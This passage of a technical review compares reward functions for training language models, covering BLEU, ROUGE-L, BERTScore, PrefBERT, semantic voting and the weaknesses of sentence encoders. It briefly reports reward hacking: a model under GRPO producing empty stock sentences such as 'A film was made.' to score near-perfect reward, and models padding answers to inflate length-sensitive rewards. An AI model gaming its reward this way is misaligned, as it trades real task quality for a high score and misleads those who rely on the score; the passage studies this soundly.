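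The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less favourable to BLEU than the 40.0 and 44.6 suggest. GRPO updated the model 1,250 times, far more than one pass of fine-tuning over the same prompts does. With as many updates as GRPO, fine-tuning beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one. On Llama, a single pass of fine-tuning was already a point better than BLEU. Chang and colleagues reasonably say that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. But anyone with good reference answers can fine-tune on them directly, and these results give little reason to expect a BLEU reward to do better.

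A random reward served as a control, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. In this experiment, it did not meaningfully improve the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from the BLEU reward depend on what BLEU measures.

Much of what the Qwen models learned was probably how to respond to the request at all. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the untrained model wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with a fragment of Korean in the middle. After training with BLEU, it wrote four headlines. Almost any measure of overlap can distinguish these two responses.

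#### People's preferences and factual accuracy

Two of the paper's authors, who had not helped set up the comparison, judged 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. In each pair, one answer came from the larger Qwen model trained with BLEU and the other from the same model trained with the reward model. One author rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other author did so in 52.5%.

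These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would both score above 50%. The second judge preferred the reward model's answer in 57 pairs, which leaves 63 for BLEU's wins and ties. If more than six of those were ties, BLEU lost more often than it won. The judges also agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. The result rules out a large loss of quality from using BLEU, which was the main worry, but it doesn't show that the two rewards are equally good.

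Chang and colleagues also checked facts with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for support for each one in web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number that are, so a model can't score well by making only one safe claim.

| Question set | Fine-tuning (one pass) | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
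| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward did best on two sets and tied on the third, and it produced answers with the highest share of supported claims on all three. This is surprising because BLEU can rank an answer with a wrong number above a reworded correct answer. It may be because a good reference contains particular names, dates and terms, and a rollout has to contain them too to match. A reward model may give more credit for a confident tone or a neat layout.

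VeriScore also makes mistakes. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka. VeriScore accepted the claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person but rejected the claim that Tanaka was still alive. All three trained models also gave Tanaka a different birthday, and VeriScore rejected every one. VeriScore also doesn't check whether an answer responds to the question.

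#### The effect of better and more numerous references

To find out how much the references matter, the researchers trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, using references from different sources.

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
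| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| Tulu 3's own references | 45.3 |

Changing only the references moved the result by almost 11 points, about as much as the whole gain from training. Combining references from five sources worked better than using any single model's answers, but not better than using the Tulu 3 references alone, which were one of the five. More references therefore helped less in training than in predicting votes, perhaps because training only has to push the model in a useful direction on average. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, also found a small benefit with a keyword-matching reward, where using three references instead of one raised the average from 30.7 to 31.1.

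A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better references. Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena at the time, yet training on its answers achieved almost nothing. This may be because its answers were too long. They averaged about 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, while rollouts were limited to 512. Against a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by 0.73 for a 512-token rollout and by 0.29 for a 300-token one. With equal precision, an answer cut off at the limit would therefore get 2.5 times the reward of one that finished at 300 tokens.

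For each of five models that supplied reference answers, the researchers compared how well BLEU matched people's votes using that model's references with how well training on those references worked. The correlation was 0.34, which they call moderately strong. With only five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the voting test is not yet a reliable way to choose references for training.

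### An independent test of the BLEU reward

Jiang and colleagues, at Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, compared their own method with BLEU. They started from the same pretrained Qwen models but picked 10,000 prompts at random and used reference answers from GPT-4o-mini. The scores are averages over five tests of open-ended answers and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
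|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |

These results confirm that training with BLEU as the reward can improve a pretrained model a great deal, and that random rewards can't. At both model sizes, BLEU did worse than fine-tuning on the same prompts and worse than a reward model. It achieved about three quarters of the reward model's gain. Jiang and colleagues attribute BLEU's weaker results to its giving equal weight to all of a reference's wording, including the parts that don't matter.

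Chang and colleagues timed BLEU at 0.0048 seconds per answer and an eight-billion-parameter reward model at 0.0393, about eight times as long. The saving per training step is proportionally smaller, because each step also has to generate the rollouts and update the model. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with the reward model, a saving of 7%. BLEU also frees the memory that a reward model would occupy, which may matter more to a small laboratory.

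### PrefBERT and the failure of ROUGE-L and BERTScore

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, started from models that could already follow instructions, the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They trained them with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers, with four rollouts per prompt, and compared four rewards:

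- ROUGE-L against a reference answer
- BERTScore against the same reference
- a reward model with three billion parameters, which doesn't use the reference
- PrefBERT, a scorer that the researchers built themselves.

PrefBERT has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model. It reads the reference and the new answer together and predicts a quality rating. The researchers trained it on 19,000 answers already rated from 1 to 5, converting each rating s to (s − 1)/4 so that the reward lies between 0 and 1. Like ROUGE-L and BERTScore, PrefBERT needs a reference, but it has learned from examples which differences from the reference matter.

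GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to about 3,300 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Using either similarity metric as the reward lowered both models' ratings, slightly for the 3B model and severely for the 1.5B model. The share of the smaller model's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or 5 fell from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore. GPT-4 rated each answer alongside the reference, which should have favoured models trained to write answers similar to it.

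BERTScore did worse than ROUGE-L on the smaller model even though it gives credit for synonyms, so tolerating rewording is not enough to make a reward safe. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a similarly poor result for a model that reconstructs a text from another model's internal activations. When the model was trained to prefer the reconstructions with the highest BERTScore, the score barely changed, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of both the gist and the details. Training on a language model's judgements of either gist or detail improved both.

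Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore give too weak a signal. Over the whole run, the 3B model's average reward rose by only 0.05 with ROUGE-L and 0.25 with BERTScore, and its answers tended to be vague. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, for example, both models only defined each one. A weak signal could explain why the 3B model changed so little. It fits the 1.5B model less well, because that model's ratings should have stayed near 3.21 if it had learned nothing. Instead, they ended up close to those of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the references, so the 1.5B model may have learned to imitate them from the metrics.

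#### The human ratings

Four of the authors also rated the 3B models' answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had written each answer. The paper's overall averages don't match its figures for the separate datasets. For example, PrefBERT's overall rating is 3.36, which is lower than its rating on any of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The table therefore gives both the published overall figure and the plain average of the three dataset ratings.

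| Training (3B model) | GPT-4's rating | Human rating, as published | Human rating, average of datasets | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |

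The human ratings don't confirm that ROUGE-L and BERTScore harmed the 3B model. The published figures show a slight improvement, but the averages of the datasets show a slight decline, and with only 150 prompts, differences this small could easily be chance. Humans didn't rate the 1.5B models, for which GPT-4's scores showed the large drops.

Leaving aside the model trained with the reward model, GPT-4 and the human raters both ranked PrefBERT first among the trained models and fine-tuning last. GPT-4 ranked the model trained with the reward model first, while people ranked it second to last. Its answers were almost four times as long as before training, and by step 60 they filled the 1,024 tokens available. The reward had risen with length, and GPT-4 also seems to rate longer answers higher, but the human raters disliked the padding.

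PrefBERT's advantage is in the quality raters perceive, which is not the same as accuracy. One prompt asks for three sentences on who Jagadeesh Kanna is. The reference calls him an actor in Kannada-language films, the untrained model calls him an actor in Malayalam-language films, and the PrefBERT-trained model calls him the founder of an online furniture shop. These can't all be right, yet the paper praises the last answer for depth and context. A bank that wants every customer to receive the same correct procedure would need a stricter test.

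### Why the studies disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | BLEUBERI | PrefBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Pretrained Qwen, lightly fine-tuned Llama | Qwen already trained to follow instructions |
| References | Answers by strong models and by people | Reddit answers, output of an older OpenAI model, web documents |
| Prompts | The 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU | About 29,500, not selected by difficulty |
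| Overlap metric | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4, with the reference in view |

The choice of overlap metric explains little of the disagreement between the two studies. Chang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen model with BERTScore and five references, and its average was 44.2, the same as with BLEU. Training with BERTScore thus added ten points in their study and lowered the ratings in the other. Chang and colleagues didn't try ROUGE-L alone, but training with a reward that combined it with BLEU gave an average of 41.6. That suggests ROUGE-L is somewhat weaker, though still far better than no training in that setting.

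The references are a more convincing explanation, and the BLEUBERI experiment with different reference sources tests their effect directly. The PrefBERT study provides indirect but strong evidence. Fine-tuning the 3B model on the references lowered its score by a full point, which suggests that they were worse than what it could already write. Some came from Reddit, where people answer casually and sometimes incorrectly. Others were existing documents for which a language model had written a matching prompt. For the prompt "Explain how Venezuela raised its minimum wage", the reference is a news report that includes the new wage in dollars at the black-market rate. A small model without access to the report can't reproduce such details, so it can only increase overlap by copying the style.

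Poor references can't be the whole explanation, because PrefBERT used the same ones and still improved both models. An overlap metric penalises an answer for differing from its reference even when the answer is better, whereas a learned scorer can still rate it highly. So good references matter more for BLEU or ROUGE-L than for a scorer like PrefBERT. Li and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with better references, which would have shown how much the poor ones contributed.

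Chang and colleagues tested the choice of prompts as well, by training the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts of different kinds:

| Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.3 |
| Easy (high initial BLEU) | 33.4 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Hard (low initial BLEU) | 45.3 |

Training with BLEU did not help on prompts where the model's answers already resembled the references. The reward presumably works best when some rollouts address the prompt and others don't. Once all of them do, the remaining differences in overlap mostly reflect phrasing. Random prompts also helped, both here and in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, so selecting hard ones isn't essential.

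The same reasoning suggests that the starting model matters, since a model already trained to follow instructions seldom misses the point of a prompt. Nobody has tested this for BLEU, because neither Chang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues ran it on an Instruct model. Jiang and colleagues did run other rewards on both kinds of model, and a reward model added 19 points to the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B but only 4 to the Instruct version, which had less to gain.

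Their own method shows that text matching can still improve an Instruct model if the reward counts the words that carry the content and the references are good. A language model picks out keywords that make up about 15% of the reference, and the reward checks whether the rollout contains them in the same order. Short programs also check style, such as length and formatting. This method raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 29.3 to 36.4. But when the researchers rewarded the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, the pretrained model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 because it wrote very long answers to fit more keywords in.

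The judges' bias toward longer answers can explain only part of the disagreement. The PrefBERT study documents this bias well, and the bias inflated the reward model's rating. But answers from the 3B models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore were only about 7% shorter than before training. That might explain a rating drop of 0.1 or 0.2, but hardly the drop of 0.6 or more for the 1.5B model. In BLEUBERI, the longest answers came from fine-tuning the larger Qwen model, averaging 947 tokens, compared with 686 for BLEU and 554 for the reward model. Length may therefore have helped BLEU a little against the reward model, although the human comparison showed no large gap between them either.

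The most likely explanation is that overlap rewards help when the references are clearly better than the model's own answers. The Tulu 3 references were clearly better than the pretrained models' answers, but the Reddit references were not clearly better than the instructed models' answers. Training an Instruct model with BLEU twice, once with good references and once with poor ones, would test this directly.

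### From reference answers to a model's own answers

An agreement reward replaces the references with the model's own rollouts, which are by definition no better than the model. BLEUBERI's 74.2% agreement with voters came from comparing answers with those of five strong models, and the paper doesn't report the same test with answers sampled from the model in training. The closest evidence is the run that used Llama-3.1-8B's answers as references, which raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 41.9. This shows that references from a model of similar size can be good enough. But that Llama model had been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so Qwen still had something to learn from the references.

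A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share p of a model's rollouts are good. Two good rollouts have an average similarity of a, two bad ones b, and a good and a bad one c. The expected agreement rewards are

good rollout: pa + (1 − p)c

bad rollout: (1 − p)b + pc

so the good rollout earns more only if p(a − c) > (1 − p)(b − c). Suppose good explanations vary in their wording, so that a is 0.10, while bad ones tend to be the same stock reply, so that b is 0.30, and c is 0.05. Then p must exceed 0.25/0.30, or 83%, before training favours good answers. With a good reference, a good rollout earns about 0.10 and a bad one about 0.05 whatever p is. Even if only one rollout in eight is good, the reference reward reinforces it.

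Agreement works much better as a reward if bad answers differ from each other as much as they differ from good ones. Then b equals c, and good rollouts earn more at any value of p. Con-RAG relies on this assumption, but BLEUBERI provides no evidence for or against it, because its reward never compares two bad answers.

Stock replies are the clearest threat to that assumption because they are so alike. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives an extreme example from a related kind of reward, which scores how well retrieved documents support an answer but not whether the answer is correct. Under GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B settled on sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact-match score was 0.5. That reward didn't measure agreement between rollouts, but these sentences would also score very well under one that did. They would score close to zero if compared with a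 good reference answer.

Even when the references are fixed, a model can develop habits that are rare in them. After training with BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that it rarely used before and that occurs in fewer than 1% of the Tulu 3 references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. Their reward barely encouraged the word, whereas an agreement reward would reinforce it.

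In Con-RAG's setting, training on reference BLEU left the model worse than before, so BLEUBERI's finding did not hold there even for the same type of reward. BLEUBERI and PrefBERT also measured the quality of single answers, not whether a model gives the same information when someone rewords the question. The evidence that BLEU works as an agreement reward therefore comes from Con-RAG's experiments.

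## Sentence embeddings instead of BLEU: translation training and semantic voting

A reward based on the cosine between two sentence embeddings can be high even when the sentences share few words. Translation researchers tested such a reward against BLEU in 2019, using reference translations. Semantic voting, a 2025 method, needs no references because it compares a model's own answers with each other, as Con-RAG does.

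### Training translation systems on sentence similarity

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, call their reward SimiLe. It has two parts:

SimiLe = LP^α × SIM

SIM is the cosine between the embeddings of the system's output and the reference translation. The encoder stores a list of 300 numbers for each word or piece of a word, and embeds a sentence by averaging the lists for its words and pieces. The researchers trained it on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases. Training raised the cosine between two paraphrases until it exceeded the cosine between one of them and the most similar unrelated sentence by a set margin.

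LP is a length penalty. Averaging makes one necessary, because a sentence written out twice has exactly the same average as the sentence written once. In early trials without a penalty, the systems produced long outputs that repeated words. BLEU's brevity penalty only lowers the scores of short outputs, and reversing it made the outputs too short, so SimiLe penalises any difference in length:

LP = exp(1 − longer length/shorter length)

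The exponent α, either 0.25 or 0.5, softens the penalty. For a sentence written out twice, LP is exp(−1), or 0.37, but the output keeps 78% of its reward when α is 0.25.

The training method is older than GRPO. For each source sentence, the system lists its eight most probable translations, and training raises their average reward, weighted by their probabilities. SIM ignores word order, so it gives a fluent sentence and a scrambled version of it the same score. To keep the output fluent, the researchers also trained the system to reproduce the reference.

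#### The argument about partial credit

Wieting and colleagues object to BLEU partly because it penalises synonyms, but they consider its insensitivity to small improvements a more serious problem in practice. A system usually improves in small steps, and BLEU does not rise when a step brings the meaning closer without matching another word sequence. Many different translations also get the same BLEU score, so the system cannot use the score to choose between them.

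They checked this by comparing the eight candidate translations of each German sentence in pairs. Two candidates got different scores 99.0% of the time with SimiLe and 85.1% with BLEU. SimiLe's lead grew with longer lists of candidates. The researchers had expected BLEU to catch up, because longer lists contain more variety, which should help BLEU if ties were its main weakness.

A simpler explanation is that SIM is a better measure of quality. On translations that people rated in 2015, SIM's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for BLEU. METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms, reached 0.59, so embeddings are not the only way to improve on BLEU.

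#### Results in four languages

The researchers trained systems to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English. They compared ordinary training on reference translations with further training on either BLEU or SimiLe. Translators also rated 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5 on how well each conveyed the reference's information.

| Language | BLEU score: ordinary | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward | Human rating: ordinary | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward |
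|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.95 | 28.28 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.29 | 17.51 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.92 | 18.23 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.00 | 15.28 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

In all four languages, training on SimiLe produced BLEU scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than training on BLEU itself. Human raters scored SimiLe above BLEU in three languages, with statistically significant differences in German and Russian. SimiLe significantly beat ordinary training only in Russian. All the ratings were very low, so this is a comparison between poor translation systems.

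Turkish is an exception, where the SimiLe system got the best BLEU score but the worst human rating because it often repeated itself. The length penalty does little to discourage small repetitions. When α is 0.25, an output two words longer than a ten-word reference loses only 5% of its reward. Wieting and colleagues suspect that SimiLe needs a system that already translates reasonably well, because the Turkish system was the weakest.

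SimiLe helped most with the most informative words. Compared with the BLEU-trained systems, accuracy (measured by F1) rose by 1.5 points for numbers and 0.7 for names, but hardly at all for words such as "the". The researchers cite earlier findings that informative words tend to get longer vectors, which gives them more influence on the average. But a translation can include the important word and still be wrong. For a Turkish sentence saying that a Dr. Caglar continued speaking, only the SimiLe system included the name, but its translation was "There are no Dr. Caglar."

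*Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation* (Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata, 2019) used a different scorer, the language encoder BERT, trained to predict people's similarity ratings for sentence pairs. Training with this reward raised a German–English system's BLEU score on all four test sets, but a reward based on shared word sequences raised it more, and some outputs did not end properly.

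### Semantic voting

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference translation with a vote among the model's own answers. (This is not the Jiang team that compared BLEU with a keyword reward.) Majority voting works for mathematics problems because the answers match exactly or not at all. Two good translations rarely match exactly, so semantic voting measures how similar the answers are instead.

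The method has five steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. An encoder called SimCSE turns each answer into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups answers whose vectors lie close together, and the method keeps only the largest group.
4. Each remaining answer gets a score equal to its average cosine similarity to the others.
5. The model trains on one pair per prompt, the answer with the highest score as the preferred one and the answer with the lowest score as the rejected one.

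If C is the largest cluster and eⱼ is the vector for answer j, the score is

sⱼ = 1/|C| × Σ cos(eⱼ, eₖ),

where the sum runs over every other answer k in the cluster. Con-RAG's group similarity reward is

rᵢⱼ = 1/((n − 1) × g) × Σ BLEU(oᵢⱼ, oᵤᵥ).

Both formulas average an answer's similarity to other answers from the same model. Semantic voting divides by the size of the whole cluster instead of the number of other answers, but this does not affect the ranking. The other differences matter more:

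| | Con-RAG | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | BLEU-1 or BLEU-2 | Cosine between SimCSE embeddings |
| Answers compared | Answers to other wordings of the question | Answers to the same prompt |
| Unusual answers | Stay in the comparison | Clustering removes them first |
| Training | GRPO on all rollouts | Preference optimisation on the best and worst answers |
| Main test | Consistency across wordings | Quality of translations and summaries |

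The semantic voting experiments test whether agreement in meaning is a useful training signal, but because the method uses a single prompt, they do not measure whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question.

#### What the average cosine selects

A little algebra shows which answer wins the vote. Suppose every vector has length 1, and let S be the sum of all the vectors in the cluster. The cosine between two such vectors is their dot product, so an answer's total similarity to the others is

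eⱼ · S − 1,

where the 1 removes its similarity to itself. The highest score therefore goes to the answer whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the sum, which is the most typical answer. A translation that is unusually good loses votes for being unusual, just as an unusually bad one does.

The formula also avoids comparing all 2,016 pairs among 64 answers, since a program only has to add up the vectors once and take 64 dot products. BLEU has no such shortcut, which is why Con-RAG compares each rollout with a small sample.

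#### Direct Preference Optimization

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without calculating rewards or advantages. For each answer, let R be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × (log R for the preferred answer − log R for the rejected answer)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.45 with β = 0.4, the value in these experiments. Further increases in the gap bring smaller and smaller gains.

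In semantic voting, the model writes its 64 answers once, before training begins. An agreement reward under GRPO can create a feedback loop in which common answers are rewarded and become more common, but this can't happen in semantic voting unless someone repeats the whole procedure.

#### Translation and summarisation results

Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and three Qwen models, all previously trained to follow instructions. They compared semantic voting with two other ways of choosing the preferred and rejected answers. In self-judging, the model grades its own answers on a five-point scale. In entropy minimisation, the preferred answers are those the model was most confident about when generating them.

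The next table gives BLEU scores against reference translations from German into English.

| Model | Before | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 16.12 | 3.45 | 18.21 | 18.04 |
| Qwen-3B | 17.64 | 18.62 | 19.32 | 20.44 |
| Qwen-7B | 16.42 | 18.34 | 7.32 | 20.19 |
| Llama-1B | 2.91 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 5.28 |
| Llama-3B | 6.35 | 4.78 | 10.52 | 8.71 |
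| Llama-8B | 20.22 | 20.83 | 0 | 20.76 |

For summaries of news articles, the measure is ROUGE-L. Qwen-3B is missing because it produced no valid summaries before training.

| Model | Before | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 13.50 | 13.54 | 1.63 | 13.72 |
| Qwen-7B | 16.44 | 7.49 | 17.65 | 20.69 |
| Llama-1B | 16.86 | 16.53 | 14.45 | 17.83 |
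| Llama-3B | 7.23 | 0.18 | 20.69 | 9.18 |
| Llama-8B | 20.68 | 0.08 | 23.23 | 20.72 |

Of the three methods, only semantic voting never caused a serious decline. Self-judging reduced two Llama models' news summaries to almost nothing, and entropy minimisation did the same to Llama-8B's German translations. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to overconfidence, since both methods rely on the model's own assessment of its outputs. Semantic voting relies on an outside encoder, which also has faults, but they don't depend on the model's confidence.

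Entropy minimisation often beat semantic voting when it did not collapse. With Llama-3B, it scored higher on all four translation tasks and both summarisation tasks, as measured by BLEU and ROUGE-L, and its score on news summaries was more than twice as high. With Llama-8B, it also scored higher on summaries of medical abstracts, by 33.9 to 29.7. Someone who can test the trained model and discard a failure might reasonably try entropy minimisation first.

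The translation gains go beyond word overlap with the reference. On MetricX, a learned quality metric that doesn't use the reference, the estimated error score for Qwen-7B's German translations fell from 5.1 to 4.2 after semantic voting.

But Qwen-7B may have had unusual room to improve, since it scored lower than the smaller Qwen-3B before training. Its reasoning was often so long that the researchers raised its output limit to keep more answers from being cut off before the final translation. Some of its gain may come from finishing more often. Llama-8B, which had the best translation scores before training, gained only about 0.5 BLEU points on average across the four languages.

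The models also trained on the source texts they were later tested on, though without the reference answers. On older test sets they had not trained on, Qwen-1.5B's average translation score rose from 18.6 to 20.9 and Llama-1B's from 7.3 to 8.2, although Llama-1B got worse at French.

#### How much information the vote contains

Because training can improve some models even when the reward is meaningless, the researchers repeated it with every pair reversed, so that the model learned to prefer the least typical answer. This nearly always left the model worse than before training, which shows that the vote contains information about quality.

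The vote's ranking of translations agrees with MetricX's less than the results might suggest. For translations by Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.10 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A τ of 0.24 means that the rankings agree on the order of 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the top and bottom answers probably helps, because the vote is more likely to order two answers correctly when their scores are very different.

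The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Results were much worse when they dropped the voting and took the preferred answer from the largest cluster and the rejected one from the smallest. Removing the clustering instead made no difference to Qwen-1.5B but harmed Llama-1B, which wrote more off-topic answers. Such answers pull the sum of the vectors away from the good answers.

Semantic voting also works with GRPO, using each answer's score as its reward. The average results were competitive, but they varied noticeably between runs. EMPO, a method that gives every answer in a cluster the same reward, varied much less. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the continuous scores caused this variation, since many of the small differences between them are noise. GRPO would make this worse because it magnifies small differences in reward.

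Replacing the scores with five levels, from 5 for the top fifth of answers to 1 for the bottom fifth, made the results much steadier. The advantages are then always about 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. Answers in the same fifth now get the same advantage, but the top fifth still gets 1.41 even if all the translations are equally good.

#### Time and the choice of encoder

Choosing the pairs by semantic voting took between 0.1% and 5% of the time the other two methods took. This time does not grow with the size of the model being trained, because the encoder stays the same. The savings apply only to choosing the pairs, and the model still has to write 64 answers per prompt and then train on them.

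Qwen-1.5B's average translation score varied little across four encoders, from 17.8 to 18.5. Llama-1B's ranged from 3.5, slightly below the untrained model's 3.6, to 5.1 with SimCSE. The researchers also tried a cross-encoder, which reads two answers together and rates their similarity. It did about as well as the embeddings on Qwen-1.5B but worse than most of them on Llama-1B. It also needs a separate run for every pair of answers.

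#### A loss of variety in meaning

An agreement reward based on BLEU makes wording more uniform, but semantic voting barely changed the variety of words in Qwen-7B's German translations. The ratio of distinct words to all words fell only from 86.4% to 86.1%, while the spread of the answers' embeddings shrank by 20%. On medical summaries, the spread shrank by 16%.

This mostly suits translation, because the source text has one meaning. It could be a problem for questions with several good answers, because a correct answer may lose the vote for being less typical. Jiang and colleagues suggest raising the temperature if users want more variety, though for a bank this would also bring back some of the inconsistency.

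### What embeddings miss

How well the vote measures meaning depends on what the encoder learned to treat as similar. Semantic voting uses the version of the *SimCSE* encoder (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) that was trained on sentences written for entailment research. For each sentence, a person had written a second that must be true if the first is true, and a third that must then be false. Training moved the first sentence's vector towards the second's and away from those of the third and of unrelated sentences.

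#### Negation

This training makes SimCSE better than most encoders at distinguishing a sentence from its negation. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 encoders on pairs of sentences that differed by about one word. Encoders trained without labelled data scored a sentence and its negation as very similar, sometimes more similar than the sentence and a version with a synonym swapped in. After further training on entailment data, the same encoders gave negations much lower similarity scores.

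More training data does not necessarily make encoders sensitive to negation. Encoders trained on 1.17 billion text pairs were again mostly insensitive to it, because only 0.24% of the pairs were entailment data. Encoders trained only on question-answer pairs were also insensitive, probably because a sentence and its negation can both be plausible answers to the same question.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports scores from nine widely used encoders for an example sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. But eight of the nine encoders placed the original sentence closer to its own negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

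These scores show how an encoder could affect a training step. The table applies GRPO to the published cosines for two of the encoders, using a hypothetical group of rollouts that contains the paraphrase, the negation and otherwise only copies of the original sentence. The BLEU-2 scores are calculated assuming that the negation just adds "not" after "may".

| Reward | Original | Paraphrase | Negation | Three advantages, in the same order |
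|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.03, −1.35, 0.32 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.07, −1.34, 0.27 |
| e5-large-v2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.28, −1.16, −0.12 |

The first encoder gives the paraphrase a far higher reward than BLEU does. The advantages are still almost the same as with BLEU, because GRPO discards the scale of the rewards. Training with this encoder would therefore still make the negation more likely and the paraphrase less likely. In semantic voting, the paraphrase would have the lowest score and become the rejected answer.

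This is a bad case for the encoders. Cao also compared thousands of sentences with both a paraphrase and a negation. The encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation to the original sentence 77% of the time when people considered the paraphrase very close in meaning, but slightly less than half the time when people considered it only roughly equivalent.

#### Numbers and names

A wrong warranty period is harder for sentence embeddings to detect than a missing "not", because "two years" and "three years" occur in almost the same contexts. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 encoders on short phrases that give a length, weight, volume or time. Two of the most downloaded encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, gave 2.5 seconds a higher similarity to 7.5 seconds than to 3 seconds. Similarity reflected shared characters more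 than numerical closeness.

The same encoders were also poor at recognising equal quantities in different forms. A time in seconds and the same time in milliseconds should have a cosine close to 1, but the highest cosine for any pair of units was about 0.9. The encoders handled number words poorly too. The Qwen encoder gave "one" a high similarity to both "1" and "0", and gave "nine liters" a low similarity to every quantity written in digits, including "9 liters".

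If the encoders treat years and months in the same way, "three years" will be closer to "two years" than "twenty-four months" is, because the wrong answer keeps the unit and form while the correct one changes both. These embeddings would then rank the answers in the warranty example as BLEU does. Opitz and Michail did not test those phrases, and SimCSE was not among their encoders, so this is a prediction from similar cases.

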